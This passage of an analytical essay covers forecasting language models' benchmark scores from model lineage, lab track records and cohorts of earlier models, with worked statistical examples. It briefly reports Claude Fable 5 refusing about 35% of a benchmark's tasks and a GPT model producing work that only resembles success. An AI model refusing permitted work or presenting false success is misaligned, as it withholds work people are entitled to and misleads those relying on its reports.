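A is 1 if one model comes directly from the other and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting procedure minimizes prediction errors plus a multiple of this penalty. A new model with few known answers therefore gets a list close to its parent's, and more answers can move it away. A grandparent's list also affects the new model's list indirectly, through the parent's.

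The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. One averaged the results of a model's close relatives on each question. The other ignored lineage and gave a neural network the model's size, architecture and type. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual overall performance:

| Method | Models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B | Models from many families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factorisation with lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
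| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural network without lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Averaging related models' scores worked much better across families than within one. This is probably because a parent's score separates strong families from weak ones but does little to rank dozens of models with the same ancestor. Within the Qwen family, the forecaster has to predict what fine-tuning or merging changed.

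How closely a fine-tuned model's scores follow its parent's depends on the skill. Within one model family, averaging the scores of related models gave predictions with a correlation of 0.612 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, which beat the more elaborate lineage-penalty method. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, averaging reached only 0.175, while the lineage penalty reached 0.702. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change instruction-following a lot while leaving specialised knowledge and complex reasoning closer to the parent's.

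Both methods use lineage, so the gap between 0.719 and 0.367 doesn't measure its value. According to the paper, the lineage penalty raises the correlation by up to 0.07 to 0.10 on certain tasks, compared with ordinary matrix factorisation. The result within the Qwen family is also uncertain, because with only 18 models in the test set, a correlation of 0.719 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.38 to 0.89. The test across families is more reliable because it used 200 models.

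Correlation measures whether predictions put models in the right order, not how far off they are. If every prediction were 20 points too high, the correlation could still be perfect. The researchers chose it because they wanted to help developers pick promising variants, which only requires a ranking. Someone forecasting a published score also needs to know the error in points.

The study covers descendants of open models, not new flagships trained from scratch, and it lists new architectures without a clear lineage as a limitation. Its method might apply to Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5. But the method treats every link between parent and descendant the same way, whether the developer fine-tuned the parent lightly or, as Cursor did, trained it much further on code. Kimi K2.5's scores would probably predict Composer 2's general knowledge better than its programming ability.

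### Once the new model has scores of its own

BenchPress, which fills gaps in a table of scores, allows a direct check of whether a lab's other models still help when the forecaster knows some of the new model's results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them twice, once from the full table and once after removing every other model from the same provider. They used two measures of error, one relative to the score and one in points. The change in error had p-values of 0.011 and 0.094, so it missed their threshold of 0.01 on both measures. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the removal made no difference.)

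When the authors instead removed all models whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's, the p-values were below 0.001 and 0.004. Both passed the threshold, even after correction for the paper's 32 tests. They conclude that BenchPress uses similarity between capability profiles, not the provider's identity.

That conclusion is right about BenchPress but is weaker evidence about labs in general. Missing the threshold doesn't show that there is no effect, and 0.011 misses it only narrowly. The two removals probably overlap, because some of the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models. BenchPress also has no lab term, such as an offset for Claude models, so removing Anthropic's models only takes away rows of data that help it learn how benchmarks relate to each other.

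The more important limit for a forecaster is that the test left half of the target model's own scores visible. If Claude models tend to be weak at mathematics, a new Claude model's own mathematics scores would already show this, and the lab's record would add little. So we can't learn from this test whether knowing the lab helps before any scores exist, when the forecaster has nothing better to use.

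Another study also suggests that forecasters can do without results from related models once they have some of the new model's own results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions. In one test, the researchers left the model's whole family, such as all the Qwen or all the Google models, out of the fitting data. The best method still had a root-mean-square error of only about 1.9 points.

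Another experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos seems to show that names help a good deal in predicting scores. They asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt gave the real names of models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when neutral labels replaced them, about the same as BenchPress's 4.63.

The experiment hid all the names at once, so it can't show how much of that 1.2-point improvement came from knowing the lab. Benchmark names also help, because they indicate what each test involves and how hard it is. The hidden scores may even be in GPT-5.5's training data, since they come from public release posts and leaderboards, and a name would then be enough to retrieve them. A cleaner test would use models released after GPT-5.5's training data ends and reveal only which lab made each one.

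### How much weight the lab's record deserves

When a forecaster has the residuals of several earlier models from one lab, the standard way to use them is partial pooling, which places the estimate between the lab's own average residual and the average for all labs. The lab's average is useful evidence, but part of it is luck, so adding all of it to the next forecast would overcorrect.

Let the true offsets on a benchmark average zero across labs, with variance B between labs. Each model's residual then varies around its lab's offset with variance W. If a lab has m earlier models, luck partly cancels out in their average residual, r̄, which differs from the true offset with variance W/m. The forecaster can now combine two estimates of the offset. One is zero, the average for all labs, with variance B, and the other is r̄, with variance W/m. If the variation is normal, the best combination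 weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

$$\text{lab offset} \approx \frac{\frac{1}{B}\cdot 0+\frac{m}{W}\cdot\bar{r}}{\frac{1}{B}+\frac{m}{W}} = \frac{B}{B+W/m}\,\bar{r}$$

The fraction on the right is the weight on the lab's own average. It is zero for a lab with no earlier models and approaches 1 as the lab releases more. It is also larger when labs differ a lot from each other and when each lab's models are consistent.

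In the invented example, Alder-4's capability predicted a logit of 0.75 on the second benchmark, or a score of 68%. Suppose that Alder has released a small, cheap model besides the three mentioned earlier, and that these four models' residuals on this benchmark average +0.8 logits. Let the standard deviation be 0.6 between labs and 0.4 within a lab. (Their squares add up to 0.52, the square of the 0.72 used earlier for the whole residual.) The weight is

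$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2/4}=\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.04}=0.9$$

The estimated lab offset is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 logits. Adding it to 0.75 gives 1.47, which raises the forecast from 68% to 81%. With only one earlier model and the same residual of +0.8, the weight would be 0.69 and the forecast about 79%.

The record also narrows the forecast. The variance left in the offset is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. Adding 0.16 for Alder-4's own deviation and about 0.20 for the error in its capability estimate gives a total of about 0.40, so the standard deviation falls from 0.85 to 0.63 logits. The 80% interval is now about 66% to 91%, compared with 42% to 86% before.

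These invented numbers overstate how much a lab's record usually tells us, because B is more than twice W. In most cases, Mertens and colleagues report more variation among a company's models than between companies. If B were 0.4 times W, which is within the range of their figures, four earlier models would get a weight of 0.62, the estimated offset would be 0.49 logits, and the forecast would be 78%.

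That ratio is only a rough stand-in because it describes scores relative to training compute, so it includes differences in general efficiency that a capability estimate would already capture. To set the weight properly, a forecaster would need B and W for residuals from a capability estimate on each benchmark, and none of these studies provides them.

The formula also assumes that models' deviations from their lab's offset are independent. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar assumption about models within a family, which have a common ability in its equations. If the deviations are correlated, four models provide less information than the formula assumes, and the weight of 0.9 is too high. The weight is also too high if Alder's offset changes between releases.

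## Why can a lab's record fail to predict its next model?

The forecast for Alder-4, the invented model, rose from 68% to 81% because Alder's earlier models scored higher than predicted from their capability. The increase assumes that the lab offset persists, meaning that whatever helped the earlier models on this benchmark will help Alder-4 as much. If only half of the +0.72 logit offset persists, the predicted logit is 0.75 + 0.36 = 1.11, and the forecast falls to 75%. If none persists, it falls to 68%.

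Partial pooling doesn't guard against this, because it corrects only for luck in the lab's past residuals. A forecaster with a hundred earlier Alder models would know the lab's past offset almost exactly and could still be wrong about Alder-4.

A forecaster who doubts that the offset persists should also widen the forecast. Let ρ be the share that persists, V the variance left in the estimate of the past offset, and B the variance between labs. If new influences replace what is lost, so that labs differ from each other as much as before, the variance of the new offset is

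$$\rho^2 V + (1-\rho^2)B$$

For Alder, V is 0.036 and B is 0.36. If ρ is one half, the variance is 0.009 + 0.27, or about 0.28, nearly eight times what it is when the offset persists fully. After adding the other errors as before, the 80% interval runs from about 52% to 89%, compared with 66% to 91% under full persistence. No published study appears to measure ρ across labs, so a forecaster has to judge it from what causes offsets and from cases in which they changed.

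### Task preparation

One likely cause is how well a lab has prepared its models for a particular kind of test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark twice, once as released and once after fine-tuning every model on the same training questions for that benchmark.

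As released, the models ranked quite differently from one benchmark to the next. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.52 over all pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. After equal preparation, τ averaged 0.76, which raises that figure to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

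Scores varied in the same way within a single model family. Among the 26 Qwen models, one component, representing general strength, explained 74% of the variation in scores as released and 93% after every model had been trained on the same tasks. The share of variation that didn't follow general strength therefore fell from about a quarter to 7%.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of uncovering it. The researchers' best evidence against that comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Among base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning was similar to the ranking by benchmark score afterwards (τ = 0.78). The match was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

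A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), used reinforcement learning at test time to bring rankings on two mathematics benchmarks into agreement, without the training data that fine-tuning needs. The method did not change rankings that already agreed. If models catch up without being shown worked answers, some probably had the ability already and were just unfamiliar with the format.

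Neither study calculates lab offsets. But if much of a model's residual comes from preparation, a lab's offset largely reflects what the lab chose to prepare for. The offset can last for years if the lab reuses its data and methods, but it can vanish in one release if the lab changes them. It is uncertain how far this applies to the latest flagship models, because Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on closed models because some companies restrict fine-tuning.

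### New training methods and new targets

OpenAI changed both its method and its preparation with o3. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, announced the model's result on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of abstract puzzles, in December 2024. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), he says that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. The rise from 5% to 75.7% is about 4.1 logits. Part of it came earlier with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but a forecast based on the GPT series would have been far too low.

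Some of that gain came from o3's general capability, since training models to reason at length helped on many tests. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training set, which would help mainly on that benchmark. Forecasters can't separate the two effects from the score alone. The distinction matters for the next forecast because a gain in general capability should carry over to other benchmarks, while preparation for one test might not.

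A lab can also prepare a model for a test much earlier, when it chooses the text for pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that converts benchmark questions and a sample of documents into lists of numbers representing their content, then scores each document by how close it is to the questions. A classifier trained to predict those scores can rank billions of other documents with little compute. A lab that began selecting data this way for one group of benchmarks could raise its residuals on those benchmarks without making a larger model, and outsiders might see no sign of the change before the results.

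### Different models under similar names

Models can look like successive steps because of their version numbers when they differ in size or purpose. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%. The gap between Haiku and Opus is about 2.2 logits, three times the offset in the Alder example. A forecaster told only to expect "Claude 5.5" could have made a reasonable forecast for the wrong model.

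Knowing the tier corrects much of that error, but models can also differ in variant and reasoning setting, which is easier to miss. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has measured GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The 5.1 and 5.3 models were Codex versions, which OpenAI made for programming, and the other two were general models. Their reasoning settings probably differed too. Part of any change in results from one model to the next may therefore come from the variant or the setting, not from a newer generation.

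### A reorganised lab

If an offset comes from a lab's people, data and priorities, replacing them should weaken it. In April 2026, for example, Meta followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark, its first model under Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired in 2025 to lead its AI work. Both models belong to Meta's lab lineage, but a forecaster in March would have had good reason to give the Llama record less weight.

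ARC Prize lists a later Meta model, Muse Spark Open, at 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. To tell from these scores whether Meta's offset changed, we would need capability estimates for the Llama and Muse models and their results on the same benchmarks under the same conditions. Without that comparison, the reorganisation is a reason to widen the forecast but not to raise or lower it.

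### Selective and missing scores

A lab's record can also mislead if the lab publishes only its most flattering scores. Suppose Alder tests Alder-4 on eight benchmarks, where its residuals are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.72 logits. If Alder publishes only the four results with the highest residuals, those residuals will average about +0.52 logits. A forecaster who treats the four results as representative, on benchmarks with a slope of 0.15 logits per point, will overestimate the model's capability by about 3.5 points. A forecast that should be 68% on the next benchmark will then be 78%.

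This matters when the earlier scores came from independent testers and the new ones come from the lab, or when an independent tester's score will decide the outcome. It would matter little if Alder always selected results in the same way and the forecaster only wanted to predict the scores Alder would publish next.

Scores can also be missing because an evaluator lacks capacity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases entirely for this reason. Safeguards interfered with testing of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through some of them. Evaluators had to report separate results for tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. A forecaster who treated the combined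 score as Fable 5's own would add a mixture of two models' results to the cohort.

### The forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex

On the same day in February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. One forecaster tried to predict the time horizon that METR would report for each. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

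The forecaster took the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, added scores from four newer benchmarks, and re-estimated each model's capability from ten tests of agentic work or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using eight models from 2025 and giving the stronger ones more weight. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 closely. But Anthropic's models had generally fallen slightly below it, while several of OpenAI's had scored above it, which looks like a small offset for each lab.

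Model habits that a lab could easily change might explain such an offset. A programmer writing in *tdko's Shortform* reports that when a task rested on a mistaken assumption, GPT-5 would keep working until it had something that resembled success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would usually stop and ask. The programmer preferred Sonnet's behaviour but thought it probably led to worse scores on METR's tasks. This is only one user's impression.

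The new models had few public scores, three for Codex and four for Opus. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Yet the method put Codex about where the forecaster's Twitter followers expected and Opus dramatically higher, because Opus scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest of the ten benchmarks according to the fit.

The logistic formula shows why one score could matter so much. A score with logit L on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a implies a capability of

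$$C = D + \frac{L}{a}$$

If D is five points too high, the capability implied by that score is also five points too high. With dozens of other scores, the mistake would hardly matter, but Opus had only three. Ho and colleagues had warned that fits like this tend to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. Later that month, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had a high ARC-AGI-2 score. When the forecaster added it, the estimated difficulty fell for ARC-AGI-2 and rose for SWE-Bench Pro, and Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus.

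The forecaster had distrusted the high estimate for Opus from the start. Anthropic had reported a score on ARC-AGI-2 but not on SWE-Bench Pro, which suggested selective reporting. OpenAI might have been just as selective, since it released Codex almost immediately after Opus and could choose benchmarks on which it expected to win. Anthropic's earlier shortfalls on METR's tasks were another reason to lower the estimate. The forecaster's own first guess therefore put the two models close together. The table compares that guess, in hours, with the followers' average and METR's results, which akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded when METR first published them.

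| Model | Followers | Forecaster | METR, first result | METR, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 14.5 | about 12 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.7 | 8.25 | 6.5 | 5.8 |

The corrected figures are lower because METR had made a modelling mistake. Fixing it reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

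For Codex, the record led people to expect too much. GPT-5.2 had reached 6.6 hours in METR's first figures, so the followers expected a gain of about a third and the forecaster expected a quarter. Codex's figure was 1% lower than GPT-5.2's. OpenAI's models had tended to beat the fitted line, which gave the forecaster some reason for optimism, but that pattern didn't help predict Codex's result either.

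Anthropic's earlier shortfalls were a reason to expect less from Opus than the method predicted, but Opus beat the forecaster's guess by two thirds, or by over a third after METR's correction. The first version of the method may have been lucky, since the version with more data ranked Codex above Opus, so Opus's score doesn't clearly show that the forecaster should have trusted the ARC-AGI-2 result.

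These are also only two outcomes, and both are noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish even obviously different models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and questions whether Opus 4.6 was really as far ahead as its estimate suggests. Still, others had underestimated progress at the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee writes that forecasts from January, when Claude Opus 4.5 led with a horizon of about five hours, already seemed much too conservative.

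### Anthropic's scores on ARC-AGI-3

Anthropic's Opus models are a more extreme test of a lab's record. The first score below comes from the April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-3. The others come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Score | Logit | Gain in logits |
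|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 | 3.3 |

The score rose by about 4.5 logits from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Most of that rise came between Opus 4.8's score, published on June 1, and Opus 5's, published less than eight weeks later on July 24.

A forecaster with only the three spring scores could have worked from two gains, which average 0.55 logits with a standard deviation of 2.2. Adding the average gain to Opus 4.8's logit gives a central forecast of 2.6% for Opus 5. If gains follow a normal distribution with that spread, the 80% interval runs from about 0.15% to 32%. The forecaster would have put the chance of a score below 5% at 62% and the chance of 30% or more at 11%.

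That forecast would have been defensible, and the result would have been surprising but not absurd. The same calculation in percentage points gives an interval from 0.5% to 3.5%, which would have almost ruled out the actual result. Even the wider interval is unreliable, because two gains are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. ARC Prize had also changed its prompt before testing Opus 4.8, and it did not retest earlier models because of the cost. It changed the prompt because GPT and Gemini models weren't explaining their actions, so the effect on Claude was probably smaller.

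Recordings of the games gave some reason to expect a large jump. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions but scored only 2.04% on that game, because it had misunderstood the rules and got stuck on the next level. In another game, Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to clear the first level, while Opus 4.8 worked out the rule almost immediately and took 24. Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of a third game, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, trying one wrong theory after another. If most of the credit comes from later levels, a model that gets better at understanding the rules could gain a lot at once. The rise on ARC-AGI-1 with o3 was another reason to allow for a very high score.

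Scores from another Anthropic tier would have helped more than the older Opus scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's "Fable-class" models reached around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, only about 0.5 logits below Opus 5. But ARC Prize's table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, so a forecaster who relied on the official results wouldn't have predicted most of the rise.

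Opus 5's general capability doesn't obviously explain its ARC-AGI-3 score. At high reasoning effort, it improved on Opus 4.8 by about 1.1 logits on ARC-AGI-2, from 72.1% to 88.3%, which is a third of its gain on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 scores may rise much more steeply with capability, or Anthropic may have prepared Opus 5 for this kind of game. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder points out that, unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's format became public, so targeted training is plausible, though there is no proof of it.

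Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, partly fit that explanation. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly.

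Someone forecasting Anthropic's next model would have to choose between these explanations or assign a probability to each. Under either one, Opus 5's large residual is a reason to raise the next forecast for ARC-AGI-3. It is a reason to raise the forecast for an unfamiliar puzzle benchmark only if Opus 5 gained mainly from better reasoning rather than from preparation.

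## Why can many earlier scores amount to little evidence?

A forecaster who doesn't trust one lab's record can use a larger cohort of models from several labs. But twelve earlier scores often provide much less evidence than twelve independent observations would, and some errors don't shrink as the forecaster collects more scores.

### Models from the same lab

Because of the lab offset, models from one lab tend to beat or miss their predicted scores on a benchmark together. Suppose a forecaster has the residuals of 12 earlier models, four from each of three labs, on the invented benchmark from the Alder example. Their average shows whether the predicted curve is too low or too high. To find how reliable that average is, assume that each residual has variance σ², any two residuals from the same lab have correlation r, and residuals from different labs are uncorrelated.

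The variance of an average of n values is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to σ². If each lab has m models, every model shares its lab with m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of rσ². The variance of the average is therefore

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent residuals it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent residuals that would give the same variance:

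$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

In the invented example, the variance is 0.36 between labs and 0.16 within a lab. Two models from one lab share only the between-lab variance, so r = 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The 12 models are therefore equivalent to 12/(1 + 3 × 0.69), or about 4, independent models. The standard error of their average is 0.37 logits, whereas treating all 12 as independent would give 0.21.

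More models from the same three labs would hardly help, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 3/r, or 4.3. A weaker correlation would reduce the effective sample size less. If the variance between labs were only 0.4 times the variance within them, r would be 0.29 and the 12 models would count as 6.5.

In real cohorts, some labs contribute many more models than others. The 84 models in the BenchPress table come from 13 providers, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos list 54 of them under OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. When labs differ in size, m becomes the number of models from a typical model's lab, which is about 11 here. If all 84 had taken the same benchmark, they would count as about 10 independent models at r = 0.69 and about 21 at r = 0.29. Nobody seems to have measured r for such residuals.

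Linguists face a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a model in which each language has one component shared with its family and another of its own. This model fitted the data far better than one that treated languages as independent.

Company names are an imperfect guide to which AI models are similar. In the family tree that *PhyloLM* (2024) infers from models' outputs, families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen form distinct branches, but OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT and some Falcon models overlap more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a company did. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong,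 although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A forecaster who treats two such models as evidence from two labs counts almost the same evidence twice.

The same research found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. This doesn't always make a forecast worse. If something raises every lab's scores on a benchmark, it will probably raise the new model's score too, and the cohort's average already includes that effect.

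A forecaster can allow for clustering without estimating r. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models from 31 families. To find how uncertain their correlations were, they repeatedly drew whole families at random and recalculated the correlations each time. A forecaster could do the same with whole labs, though three labs would give few distinct draws.

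Benchmarks cluster too, which makes a new model's seed scores less informative. Desai and colleagues found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Four seed scores from multiple-choice tests may therefore provide less information than four from tests with different formats.

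### A model from a lab outside the cohort

Suppose a fourth invented lab, Birch, releases its first model, and the curve predicts a score of 68%. Birch's unknown lab offset has a variance of 0.36, the model's own deviation adds 0.16, and uncertainty in the cohort's average adds 0.13. The total is 0.65, so the standard deviation is 0.81 logits. Thousands more models from the other three labs would reduce it only to 0.80, because they don't help the forecaster estimate Birch's offset.

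That calculation assumes that the forecaster knows how much labs differ. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate this from three lab averages, which may lie close together by luck. If lab averages follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from three of them will be less than a third of the true value about one time in ten. The forecaster would then conclude that labs hardly differ on this benchmark and make the forecast for Birch much too narrow.

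Student's t distribution gives wider intervals when a standard deviation is estimated from few observations. Suppose the variation observed in the three labs happens to equal the true variation. Ignoring errors in the capability estimate, the 80% interval for Birch's model runs from about 36% to 89%. It would run from 43% to 86% if the forecaster had known the variances in advance.

### Models stronger than the whole cohort

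A forecast can also fail because the new model is stronger than every model in the cohort. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models.

In one test, they split the models at random, fitted each method to three quarters of them and predicted the rest. In the other, they fitted each method to the weakest half and predicted the strongest 30%. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for five of the methods:

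| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average over 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression, best of 10,000 question sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Regression, one random question set | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| GP-IRT, which models question difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, an adjusted average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression had the smallest error on the random split, but on stronger models its error was almost three times that of the plain average. Having the new models answer 200 questions instead of 50 reduced the plain average's error to 2.0 points, but the regression's only to 11.1. The regression had learned a relationship from weaker models, and that relationship didn't hold for stronger ones.

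AIPW held up better because it starts from the new model's own average on the 50 questions. It then adjusts that average if older models' answers suggest that those questions are easier or harder than the rest. On stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though by only 0.6 points overall. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly every method except the plain average, including AIPW, tended to have larger errors for models that answered less like the older ones.

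Predicting a full score from some of a benchmark's questions is related to forecasting a launch score, but the tasks differ. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes such prediction from filling in a model's missing score on a whole benchmark, although its own method treats both as one problem. Forecasting before a launch is harder because the forecaster has no answers from the new model and so can't fall back on a plain average. But Zhang and colleagues left out a fifth of the models between the weaker and stronger groups, so the gap was probably larger than the one between a typical flagship and its predecessor. Their error figures therefore don't apply to launch forecasts, though learning only from weaker models is still a danger there.

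In BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted whole-benchmark scores for the newest third of their models from three seed scores each, using either the oldest third or the middle third as the cohort. The more recent cohort gave better predictions (p = 0.002). With the full table available, however, higher-scoring models were easier to predict than lower-scoring ones. Strong models therefore don't seem unpredictable in themselves. The first one to reach a new level is probably harder to predict because it has no close equals in the cohort.

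Scores near the top of the cohort may also be poor evidence about capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) analysed question-level results from five benchmarks and found that each was most informative about models below its 90th percentile of capability and least informative about the strongest ones. A forecaster extrapolating to a new flagship relies most on those strongest models.

### The shared time trend

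Two benchmarks can seem to predict each other well because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI takes this agreement as support for summarising capability in one number, as its index does.

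Epoch AI also warns that the range of models affects these figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and nearly any test would rank the 2025 model higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings may differ from those of other benchmarks more often. Epoch AI explains in its newsletter that the wide range of release dates helps explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ, including METR's time horizons and FrontierMath.

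Some pairs of tests had few models in common. The analysis required at least five, and five models in random order would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI adds that the choice of models to test may bias the results.

The next table shows invented scores for 12 models on two tests, with the models in the same order in both columns.

| Release season | Test X | Test Y |
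|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 10, 14, 17, 21 | 18, 27, 15, 22 |
| Spring 2025 | 38, 42, 47, 50 | 49, 41, 52, 44 |
| Spring 2026 | 70, 73, 77, 80 | 68, 79, 76, 72 |

The rank correlation is 0.90 across all 12 models, but it is 0 within each of the first two seasons and 0.2 within the third. The model with the best score on X in spring 2026 came third of four on Y. A model's score on X is a very good guide to its season, but a forecaster who knows the release date already knows the season.

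The logistic curve explains why the correlation shrinks. Suppose two benchmarks have the same slope and independent residuals with variance R. If differences in capability account for a variance V in their logits, the correlation between them is

$$\frac{V}{V+R}$$

If capability rises 14 points a year, models released evenly over three years would span 42 points, with a standard deviation of about 12. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.15, that gives V = 3.3. With R = 0.52, as in the Alder example, the correlation is 0.86. The capabilities of models released within one season might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, which on the same benchmarks gives V = 0.20 and a correlation of 0.28.

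*The Price of Intelligence* reports, for example, that among models within a narrow band of ability, scores on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability.

Release dates don't explain all of the agreement between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released afterwards. Their findings held in both groups, including that tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often rank models about as similarly as tests of the same ability do. But each group included models of very different strength, so this doesn't show how well one flagship's scores predict another's within a single season.

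The trend can also make a lab's record look more informative than it is. Alder's first three models improved steadily on the first invented benchmark. If other labs' scores rose just as fast, a forecaster could have predicted most of Alder's improvement from the release dates alone.

### Missing and selected scores

Evaluators often run hard, expensive benchmarks only on strong models. The cohort for such a benchmark may consist of flagships from a few labs, released within a few months of each other. A forecaster who used it to predict a small, cheap model's score would have to extrapolate from stronger models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their table has more scores for popular models on popular benchmarks, and that developers often report scores on different tests for newer models than for older ones. The usual mathematical guarantees for filling in a table assume that the known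 scores are a random sample, and these gaps violate that assumption.

Labs' selective reporting can bias a whole cohort. Suppose every lab ran the second Alder benchmark but published the result only if the model's residual was positive, while an independent tester will publish the new model's score whatever it is. If the full set of residuals had a standard deviation of 0.72 logits, the published ones would average about +0.57. Even if the residuals were independent, collecting more of them would only reduce the standard error, from about 0.13 with 12 published scores to 0.04 with 100. The average would still be about 0.57 too high, and the smaller standard error would make the forecaster more confident in it.

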